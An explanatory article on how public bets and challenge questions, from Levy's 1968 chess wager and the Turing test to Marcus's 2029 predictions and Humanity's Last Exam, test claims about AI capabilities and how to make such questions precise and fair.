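# Testing predictions about AI capabilities through public challenge questions

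## What a public challenge question is

A public challenge question is a publicly stated question or task, with a date, used to test a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) will or will not be able to do. People who disagree about the pace of AI can argue for years without either side conceding anything, because words like "understand" and "soon" can be read in different ways. A challenge question turns part of the disagreement into a question that will have an answer by a known date. The practice goes back at least to 1950, and its subjects have included chess, conversation, mathematics and unloading a dishwasher.

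A bet made in 1968 shows the form of a public challenge question. David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading figure in AI, in a game at a party. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would. Levy won the bet in August 1978 by defeating the strongest chess program of the day, according to the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*.

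The general claim behind this exchange was that chess programs would soon overtake strong human players. The much narrower question was whether a program would beat David Levy within ten years. Test conditions specify how the test is run. In chess, they include the program, the machine, the number of games and the speed of play. McCarthy's remark didn't specify any of these, and "beat" could have meant winning one game or a whole match. Someone also has to judge the result. The rules of chess mostly determine who won, but an essay or a conversation needs a human judge. The written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true are called its resolution criteria.

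Each side then stakes something on its view or states a probability. Onlookers learn little more from a bet at even odds than that each side thinks it will probably win. A probability such as 20% is more informative, and anyone can later check a series of these forecasts against what happened.

### Language models and benchmarks

Recent challenge questions are mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns the statistical patterns of human language and uses them to predict the next word, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. It produces an answer, an essay or a computer program by repeating that prediction. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and often connect it to tools such as a web search. Its test performance therefore depends partly on elicitation, meaning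 the prompts, tools, attempts and effort that people use to get its best performance.

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, often thousands, with an answer key or scoring rule. Researchers run different models on the same items and report the share each gets right.

The large number of items makes the score stable. If a model can answer 80% of the items of some kind, the standard error of its score on 2,000 of them is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the score will nearly always fall between 78% and 82%. On a single item the model can only score 0% or 100%, and a correct answer is weak evidence about its general level. This model would pass with probability 0.8, and one that can answer half of such items would pass with probability 0.5, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger model by only 1.6.

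A stranger can also read a single question in a minute, and an expert can review the whole answer, including the steps that led to it. Its author can write it the day before the test, which guards against leakage, the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. Benchmark items, by contrast, have often been on the web for years. A benchmark also doesn't include a forecast or a date, so it becomes part of a challenge question only when someone forecasts that a model will, or will not, reach a certain score by a certain day.

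### Five common forms

Most challenge questions take one of five forms. The forms differ in precision (how little room the result leaves for dispute) and breadth (how much of the original claim the result bears on).

Levy's bet had the simplest form, a single question with a yes-or-no answer. Such a question can be very precise and takes few resources to run, but it is also the narrowest form. Beating one chess master doesn't show whether a program can translate, and a program may have lost only because of a single bug.

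An exam is broader because it samples a whole subject. It also comes with a marking scheme and a human baseline, which is the score that a named group of people gets on the same questions under stated conditions. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged “mathematics”*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on a model that reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett over Caplan's own university exams. But an exam is designed to separate human candidates from one another, so it leaves out abilities that all of them have and a machine may lack.

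A list of tasks can cover more than one subject. Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, asked readers for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do, for use in a survey in which AI researchers would predict when AI could do each one. Grace wanted tasks from across the field, some nearly within reach and some very hard. The examples included assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, beating the best human runner over five kilometres of rough ground, and winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which came within reach nine years later. Tasks in such a list vary a good deal in precision. Beating a runner in a race is a clear test, but "answer tech support questions as well as humans can" does not specify which humans or which questions.

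One reader who replied to Grace argued that separate systems may master two tasks well before any one system can do both, and that combining abilities may be the hard part. Anyone who draws up a list of tasks therefore has to state whether one system must do them all, and how many tasks are enough. The bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage is also based on a list of tasks.

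A question can define a milestone with a benchmark threshold instead of a verbal description. A milestone is a stated level of performance, and people forecast whether AI will reach it by a given date. One bet combined benchmark thresholds with physical tasks. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market page, records that the bet's two backers, who expected slow progress, would win if no more than one item on their list came true by the end of 2025. The physical tasks also had numerical thresholds. A robot had to unload a dishwasher in less than 120% of the average human time, and a Tesla had to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

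Before the deadline, one of the backers wrote that they would very likely lose because their timelines had been "simply too long". They thought they might avoid losing only if researchers stopped publishing results on the benchmarks. Bets like this depend on people outside the bet to keep running the test. A model may also score highly without having the practical ability that made the benchmark seem worth betting on.

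A forecasting tournament is the broadest format. Its organisers publish many questions with resolution criteria, a crowd of participants gives a probability for each, and the organisers score everyone once the answers are known. Participants can express degrees of belief instead of picking a side. But a tournament may miss the disagreement that people care about. Two people who disagree fiercely over whether AI can reason might give nearly the same probabilities on every question, and so get nearly the same scores.

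### Forecasts and bets before 2012

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the first famous example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later versions, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person, are called the Turing test.

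Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer could play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity Turing gave for the machine then running at Manchester. Turing specified a date, a success rate, a time limit and a hardware limit, but no judge or stake. In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That second forecast would be hard to settle because people would disagree over whose speech counts.

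Seven years later, in 1957, AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder predictions in a joint lecture, which Simon delivered. It was printed in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces its main passages. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", but the second option was so loose that much of psychology arguably met it already.

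Of the four predictions, the one about chess had the clearest outcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange from a year after Kasparov's loss, in which Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. For chess, that is hard to reconcile with the words "within ten years". But Simon was free to grade his own predictions because he had no opponent and no agreed judge.

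Levy had an opponent in McCarthy, whose claim was more modest than Simon and Newell's. It set a later date and required a win over an International Master, a title well below world champion, but it still failed. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts that Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He played the deciding match in Toronto against a program that one of the museum's pages calls CHESS 4.6 and the other calls CHESS 4.7. In 1973 Levy had written that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years. The result would have been close by then, since programs began to beat some of the top human players in the late 1980s.

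The most elaborate of the early bets is still running. It was the first entry at the Long Bets Foundation, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up in 2002 to keep public records of wagers that might take decades to settle. As Wired described the idea, a sceptic who heard a grand claim could ask its author to bet on it. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil staked $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity, so each man mainly risks his reputation.

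Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules to fill these gaps. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each. The judges then label each candidate human or machine and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

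Even a computer that imitated people perfectly could fail the ranking condition. If the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, the computer would meet the condition in 9 trials out of 16, or about 56%, because the foils compete for the same places. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee decides. With three trials, this computer would have a 92% chance of meeting the ranking condition often enough if one success were required, and an 18% chance if all three were.

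Two announcements have tested how firmly the parties hold to their rules. One came in 2014, when the University of Reading declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute chats. The pass mark was 30%, taken from Turing's forecast that judges would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil, who stood to gain, found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript to show it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

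The later result is much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then tried to pick the human. Interrogators picked the model GPT-4.5 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. That rate depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers had told the model to play a particular human character, and without that instruction its rate fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen attributed the model's success to humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge. The respondent in Turing's own sample dialogue makes a similar mistake when asked to add 34957 and 70764, pausing for half a minute and then giving an answer that is 100 too low.

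These interrogators were right 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%, so his forecast has come true about 25 years late. A strict reader could still object that Turing assumed a computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage. That is far too little to hold the 405 billion adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1, which interrogators took for the human 56% of the time.

The experiment does not settle the bet. Its longest conversations, in a follow-up, lasted 15 minutes, while Kurzweil's rules require two hours. Its interrogators were students and paid online participants rather than judges chosen by a committee. Specialists also disagree about what such results mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that some people treat passing the test as a sign of intelligence, others accept that a language model has passed but deny that it is intelligent, and others deny that any language model has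 passed.

Kurzweil has not changed his predicted date. In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025), he called the Turing test "not very well defined" and predicted about five years of disputed claims, ending in 2029 with general agreement that machines had passed. The bet remains open. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of 524 people on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

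## Turning a claim about AI into a question with an answer

Kurzweil had to write detailed rules for the Turing test before he and Kapor could bet on it, even though Turing had already described a specific game. A claim such as "AI lacks common sense" is much harder to test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus made that claim in the title of a January 2025 essay, *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. "Common sense" covers a wide range of abilities, and "lacks" could mean having none of it or having less than a person has. If a chatbot gives a hundred sensible answers and one silly one, a sceptic can say the claim is proved and an enthusiast can say it is refuted.

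To test the claim, someone has to pick one part of common sense and find a question that is easy for people who have it and hard to answer without it. Davis (2013) had tried this more than a decade earlier in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote in 2012 that was published in a journal in 2014. He narrowed the subject to "real-world reasoning" and gave examples. In one, someone pours milk from a bottle into a pitcher and the pitcher overflows. Which is bigger, the bottle or the pitcher? Davis wrote that no program could answer this or countless similar questions.

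The expected answer is the bottle, but that assumes the pitcher started empty. If it was already half full, a small bottle could have made it overflow. A careful author would add the word "empty". The question also has only two likely answers, so a program that guesses will be right half the time.

The same essay describes a test that guards against guessing, the Winograd schema. It is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full" and the same sentence ending in "empty". The task is to say what "it" refers to. Changing the word switches the answer from the cup to the bottle but leaves the other clues unchanged, so a program that always picks the same container gets one sentence wrong. Programs eventually beat this test too. Davis's list *Surveys and commentary* includes *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*,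 a December 2023 article he wrote with Marcus and three others.

### Davis's three astronomy problems

Davis also wanted examples from science, since few people would deny that a highly intelligent computer needs scientific reasoning. He tried three questions on Wolfram Alpha, a system that answers queries by applying formulas to a large database. Within seconds, it could give the distance between Jupiter and Mars on a day in 1604, but it failed on all three questions, although its database held the facts and formulas they required.

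One question was whether there is ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next. The answer is no, because lunar eclipses happen only at full moon, when the earth is between the sun and the moon and can cast its shadow on the moon. Solar eclipses happen only at new moon, when the moon is between the earth and the sun. A lunar month lasts 29.53 days, according to Macmillan's *Ancient astronomers measured the size of Earth*, so new moon and full moon are about 14.8 days apart. The gap varies by up to a day or so because the moon's speed varies, but it is always much longer than one day.

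A reader can work this out without knowing the date of any eclipse. Davis argued that the question is hard to automate because it is about all times rather than a particular time. He thought it the easiest of his three questions for a human reader and the hardest for a program. It is also easy to memorise, because the answer is a single word that never changes.

Another question was whether the sun or Sirius looks brighter to an astronomer near Polaris. Sirius is 8.6 light years from the sun, and Polaris is roughly 430, so the distances from Polaris to the two stars differ by at most 2%. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so this difference can change their relative brightness by at most about 4%. Sirius looks brighter because it gives out more than 20 times as much light as the sun.

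The Sirius question tests whether a system can change its point of view. From the earth, the sun looks about ten billion times brighter than Sirius, and nearly everything people have written about the two stars is from that viewpoint. But this question also has a fixed answer, and a guess has an even chance of being right.

The remaining question was when the sun will next rise over Aristarchus, a crater on the moon. The answer depends on when someone asks. The sunrise line moves across the moon's surface at 360/29.53, or about 12.2 degrees a day, and reaches 90° west at full moon. Aristarchus is at about 47° west, so the sun rises there roughly three and a half days before each full moon. The moon is full on 24 December 2026, so the right answer on 5 December is "around 20 December", but on Christmas Day it is a date in January.

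A memorised date would be wrong within a month, but a system could memorise the rule or look up a table. The question also doesn't specify how exact the answer must be. One judge might accept "20 December", while another might want the hour. Davis dealt with this in a later problem about a satellite's longitude, where any answer within 3 degrees counted as correct.

Davis estimated that the makers of Wolfram Alpha could extend it to answer questions like the Sirius and Aristarchus ones with a few hours' work. They would need a formula for the brightness of any star seen from any other, and another for sunrise at any point on the moon. He thought extending the system to a reasonable range of questions like the eclipse one would be "certainly difficult, probably impossible for practical purposes".

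### Variants that a memorised answer would not fit

Davis returned to the eclipse question after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. He thought such a model might find the answer in its training text if someone had written that the two kinds of eclipse are never less than about 14 days apart, but he considered this unlikely. Probably nobody had written such a sentence, and even if someone had, the model would still have to infer that the answer to whether they are ever one day apart is "no". Language models of the time were bad at negation, at words like "ever" and "all", and at yes-or-no questions.

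His stronger argument was that success of this kind would not carry over to similar questions that nobody had bothered to write down. He gave four examples, which he thought a little harder than the original but not very hard:

- Is the sun ever directly overhead two hours after sunrise? No. The sky turns by 15 degrees an hour, so the sun needs at least six hours to climb the 90 degrees from the horizon. Davis suggested the moon or Jupiter as replacements for the sun, and then the answer becomes yes, because either can already be high in the sky at sunrise.
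- Are the summer and winter solstices ever two months apart? No. They fall on opposite sides of the earth's orbit, about six months apart.
- Is sunrise anywhere on earth ever at 7 a.m. one day and 11 a.m. the next? Yes, very close to a pole. When the sun first sets after the continuous daylight of summer, it does so in the north, as Encyclopedia Arctica's *Daylight and Darkness in High Latitudes* explains, and it rises again soon after midnight. By the start of the polar night, sunrise has moved to about noon. Some 70 kilometres from the pole this whole change takes about three days, so sunrise can move by four hours from one day to the next.
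- Does the sun ever set two hours after it rises? Yes, near the polar circles in midwinter.

A program that always answers "no" would get the original eclipse question right but only two of these four. A program that guesses on all five has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score.

A variant can also reveal that a method works only some of the time. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) describes questions about whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise or counterclockwise on a map. OpenAI's o1-preview answered by looking up the cities' latitudes and longitudes and applying a standard formula for the area of a polygon on flat paper. The sign of the result gives the direction. This worked for every example Davis tried, because all the cities were in the Western Hemisphere.

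He then proposed San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth. The formula gives clockwise on a flat map that splits the world down the middle of the Pacific, but the real route across the Pacific runs counterclockwise. Davis didn't run this variant because it wasn't in his original set.

### How models have done on Davis's questions

Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on the three astronomy problems or the four variants. Davis's own list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, covers tests from 2016 to July 2025 and has no entry for them. Results on similar questions have improved so quickly that current models would probably get them right, though this is a guess.

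The closest published evidence comes from eight questions about eclipses seen from the moon, printed in full in *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023). Davis wrote them for a joint project with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. In each question, an astronaut stands on the near or far side of the moon during a lunar or solar eclipse and looks towards the earth or the sun, which gives eight combinations. Every question has the same eight possible answers, so a guess has a one in eight chance of being right instead of one in two.

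In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 the eight questions about eclipses that summer. They thought an elementary-school understanding of eclipses was enough to answer them all. GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with a tool for writing and running programs. Someone guessing at random would get at least two right 26% of the time, so this was barely better than chance.

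When Davis repeated the test with o1-preview in September 2024, it got all four near-side questions right. It then gave the same four answers for the far side, where they are all wrong. An astronaut there can never see the earth, because the moon is in the way, but can see the sun during a solar eclipse. Davis had predicted this kind of failure, in which a model answers a question correctly but fails on a variant of it. Memorisation doesn't explain it well, though, because the answers to all eight questions had been online for a year, and a model that had memorised them would have got the far side right too.

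Of the 105 science and mathematics problems, o1-preview solved 90, far more than GPT-4 had. By the following summer, Davis was finding it hard to write problems that the best models couldn't solve. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with web search on, scored about 83% on mathematics problems by "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to confuse it.

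The problems it missed included one that no system Davis had tried since 2023 had solved. A satellite passes directly above a place at 40° north, and the task is to work out when it next crosses the plane that contains that circle of latitude. The plane is parallel to the equator, and the satellite is so far out that it crosses the plane while above a point only about 8° north. The models treated being directly above 40° north and being in the plane as the same condition. They read both as "directly above" with one wording, and both as "in the plane" when Davis added the size of the orbit.

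Spatial problems remained difficult after that. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 50% on a spatial visualisation task without tools or special prompts, compared with about 79% for people. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

Davis and Aaronson's tests also show how easily experts make mistakes when writing questions. They left out the side length of a tetrahedron in one problem and had to reword another because it was ambiguous. They deleted a third after running it, because its answer turned out to be an open problem in coding theory. More than a year later, they found that they had miscalculated one of the answers. None of these errors changed a grade, since the systems had made much worse mistakes on the remaining problems. But in a bet over a single question, one such error could decide who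 wins.

### Marcus's five predictions for 2029

Davis's questions are about what a system can do at the time of testing, but a forecast also needs a date. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In his open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called the term AGI "pretty vague" and defined it as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. That definition is still too loose to bet on, so he replaced it with five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029, adapted from a text he had written with Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them.

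Several words in the list leave room for dispute:

| What AI will not be able to do in 2029 | Disputable words | An easy reading | A hard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain what is going on | "accurately" | A correct outline of the plot | Every character's motives correct |
| Read a novel and answer questions about it | "reliably" | 90% of answers correct | Almost no errors on any novel |
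| Work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | "competent", "arbitrary" | A simple meal in a typical home | Restaurant standard in any kitchen |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code from a description in ordinary language | "reliably", "bug-free" | The program passes an agreed set of tests | Nobody ever finds a bug |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | "arbitrary" | Most proofs in a random sample | Any proof that an opponent picks |

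The word "arbitrary" can make the largest difference. Suppose a robot can cook in 95% of kitchens. It has a 95% chance of passing in one kitchen picked at random, but only a 36% chance of passing in all 20 of 20. If Marcus could choose the kitchen, he would look for one of the 5% where it fails. A few days later, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) changed the phrase to "any old random kitchen", which suggests a random choice and so an easier test.

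In the coding prediction, "bug-free" matters more than "10,000 lines". If a system makes one mistake per 10,000 lines on average, and its mistakes are independent, only about 37% of its programs of that length will have no bugs. It is unclear whether that counts as "reliably". Nearly all modern software also uses existing libraries, but Marcus ruled out "gluing together" code from them without specifying how much library code is allowed.

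Even the date is uncertain, because Musk's prediction was for 2029 and Marcus's conditions apply "in 2029", which could mean the first or last day of the year. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks, since three separate systems would not be general. This requirement follows from the idea of AGI, and a reader of Grace had raised the same issue in 2016, but it makes the bet harder for Musk's side to win. It also leaves unclear whether a chatbot that passes requests to several specialised models counts as one system.

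Marcus's list was an opening offer, and he asked anyone who accepted to contact him to agree on ground rules. Others added to the stake until it reached $500,000, but Musk did not reply, so no opponent challenged Marcus's wording. Marcus later used an expanded list of ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Brundage.

### Replacing "reliably" with an error rate

A number can replace some of these words. In 2016, for example, one of Grace's readers proposed a robot that sorts unfamiliar objects with a success rate of at least 99%. Ren and Khoja (2025), two researchers who expect fast progress, give a more detailed example in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, a post on the newsletter *AI and Its Consequences*. Under the touch-move rule in chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if a legal move exists. Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI would be able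 to judge "highly reliably", from video, whether a player has broken this rule.

The criteria define "highly reliably". The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. In cases people find ambiguous, it must give a reasonable justification for its decision more than 90% of the time. Testers must also have had ample opportunity to look for videos of real games that it misjudges, and it must be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules.

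Once the claim includes a number, a tester can calculate how large the test must be. A system that misses 1% of violations would still catch all of 100 clear violations 37% of the time. To have 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clear violations with no misses. Ren and Khoja didn't specify a sample size or a limit on false alarms. Without that limit, a system that reported a violation in every video would miss nothing and meet the 1% condition. Only the loosely worded comparison with a careful person rules out such a system.

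Someone still has to judge what counts as "blatant", "reasonable" or "ample". The search for difficult videos creates another problem, because an error rate is meaningful only for a defined set of cases. If testers collect the videos that the system gets wrong, its error rate on their collection will be high however well it does on ordinary games.

Other questions in the same post range from strict to very loose. One requires an AI to rewrite a software project of more than 500,000 lines in another programming language and the result to pass all of the project's existing tests, which is much easier to check than "bug-free". For a question on number theory, Ren and Khoja named the mathematician who would judge the AI's paper and limited the AI's computing budget to $100,000. But they also predicted that AI will make a "pretty good" full-length film, a standard at least as vague as anything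 in Marcus's list.

The 1% threshold is partly arbitrary, since a system that misses 1.1% of violations is almost as useful as one that misses 0.9%. But if the two sides don't set a threshold beforehand, they will have to argue about it once they know the score, when each has a reason to prefer a different number.

### What a complete question must state

A complete challenge question must include the ten items below. Davis's eclipse question lacked half of them, but he meant it only as an illustration and never offered it as a bet. The right-hand column shows one way to fill them in.

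| Item | Davis's eclipse question | A possible complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Programs cannot do real-world reasoning | Language models cannot reason about astronomical situations that nobody has written about |
| Questions or tasks | One question | 40 new yes-or-no questions by a named astronomer, half with the answer "yes" |
| System | Wolfram Alpha | The public model that ranks first on an agreed leaderboard on the day of the test |
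| Conditions | Not stated | One attempt per question, each in a new session, with no web search |
| Correct answers | "No" | The astronomer's answers, which two colleagues check before the test |
| Pass mark | Not stated | At least 90% correct |
| Human baseline | Anyone with a basic understanding of eclipses | The average score of 30 first-year physics students on the same questions, without web search |
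| Deadline | None | The end of 30 June 2027, Greenwich time |
| Judge, and what happens if something goes wrong | Not stated | The astronomer, who removes any faulty question before seeing the model's answers; the bet is off if fewer than 35 remain |
| Forecasts or stakes | None | A probability from each side, published before the test |

If all 40 questions remain, the model needs 36 correct answers to pass. A model that only guessed would pass about once in 11 million attempts. A model that can answer 95% of such questions would pass about 95% of the time, while one that can answer exactly 90% would pass about 63% of the time.

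## What makes a question fair to both sides

A challenge question can have a deadline, a judge and a pass mark and still favour one side. A sceptic could propose that the eclipse questions be written by an astronomer who has spent months collecting problems that models get wrong, and an enthusiast could propose one who writes questions straight from a popular textbook. A fair question has to measure the ability in dispute, and people have to be able to do the task set for the machine. Nobody should choose items for the result they will give, and both sides should agree on the standard before they see any answers.

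### Measuring the ability in dispute

Construct validity, an idea from educational testing, is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of language models that mark students' work, follows the field's usual definition, in which validity depends on whether scores support how people interpret and use them. A score is therefore valid only for a particular claim. A high mark in a law exam may be good evidence that a model knows general legal rules but poor evidence that it could represent a client.

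The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a question is fair. It consists of small games whose rules the model must work out by playing. The ARC Prize team built it to test general reasoning rather than stored knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. Later models have scored much higher. The ARC Prize team credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, but the format of the games had become public before Anthropic developed the model, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles.

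Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, provides a check on the ARC-AGI-3 gain. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor on Witness, but by far less. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

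The ARC-AGI-3 score probably measured a mixture of reasoning and familiarity with this kind of game. That doesn't matter if the two sides disagree about whether AI will master such games. But if they disagree about reasoning in unfamiliar situations, they need at least one more test in a format that developers haven't seen.

People also prepare for exams. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that studying for a test builds understanding in people, while optimising an AI for a test only makes it better at that test. "Only" seems too strong. Students can cram without understanding much, and Opus 5 did make some progress on Witness.

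The gap between what a test measures and what people care about is often largest for claims about work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the day-to-day work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. An enthusiast who had bet that these two would lead the index could have won, and so could a sceptic who had bet that they would fall short of an employee's standard.

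### Comparing machines with people

A question that most people would fail can't show that a machine lacks an ordinary human ability. The simplest safeguard is to try the question on people. A participant in a 2022 online discussion of Marcus's film and novel tests proposed that a small panel write the questions beforehand and first check how well people answer them. The participant had drafted questions about *Jaws* and thought through what a reader must understand to follow *Wuthering Heights*.

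Testing people who watched the film the evening before would help define "reliably" as a number. If they answer 85% of the questions correctly, it would be odd to demand 99% from a machine. The same participant wanted two panels to judge the answers. One would decide whether each answer was acceptable, even if it sounded like a machine. The other would guess which answers came from the AI, and might well mistake some of the weaker human answers for the AI's.

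Another participant pointed out that a model's training data would contain a huge amount of commentary on both works, so the panel would need something much more obscure. The commentary also affects the choice of human baseline, because viewers who have seen *Jaws* once are a poor comparison for a system trained on decades of reviews. Film students might be a better one.

Comparing a model with a different group of people can greatly change the result. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* examines who those test takers were.

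The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had arrived at its figure. The best match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. GPT-4 had scored 298. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups:

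| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeating the exam | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez took the published average for first-time candidates, which comes to 287.6 for the whole exam, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and inferred their spread from the pass rate in New York. If 62% of first-time candidates scored below 298, the standard deviation must be about 34 points, and about 30% of candidates fell below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 70% who passed, and 32 of those 70 scored below GPT-4, which is roughly 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but the 45th in its results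 section fits the other figures better.)

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and the right row to use depends on the claim. For "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam", percentiles are irrelevant, because its score of 298 is comfortably above the pass mark of 270. For "GPT-4 does as well in the exam as people who become lawyers", the bottom row is the fairest, and the model's written work looks weak there. Hardly anyone was asking about the comparison in the top row.

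Martínez also argues that the test conditions favoured GPT-4, because people sit the exam without books, while a model has absorbed so much text in training that it is effectively taking an open-book exam. This is only partly convincing, since human candidates also spend months memorising rules, and that is considered fair. The better argument is that the same score may not imply the same skill. An examiner can assume that a person who knows the rules has also picked up some skill in applying them, but that assumption may fail for a system with a vastly larger memory.

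### Questions kept because models fail them

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted partly by a prize fund of $500,000. The first step in choosing the questions was to see whether AI could already answer them (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

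Contributors tested each question on four leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers and the organisers then cut these to 2,500.

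Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly produces low scores whatever the models can do, as does collecting only chess videos that a system misjudges. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 800 of them. The filter discards those 800, and the model scores 0% on the remaining 200. The score would be the same if the model could answer only 100 of the original questions, or 990.

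The models used to filter the questions scored slightly above zero on the finished exam, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero, but they still present the results as evidence of a significant gap between AI and human experts. The low scores alone can't establish that gap, because the filter would have produced them even if the gap were small.

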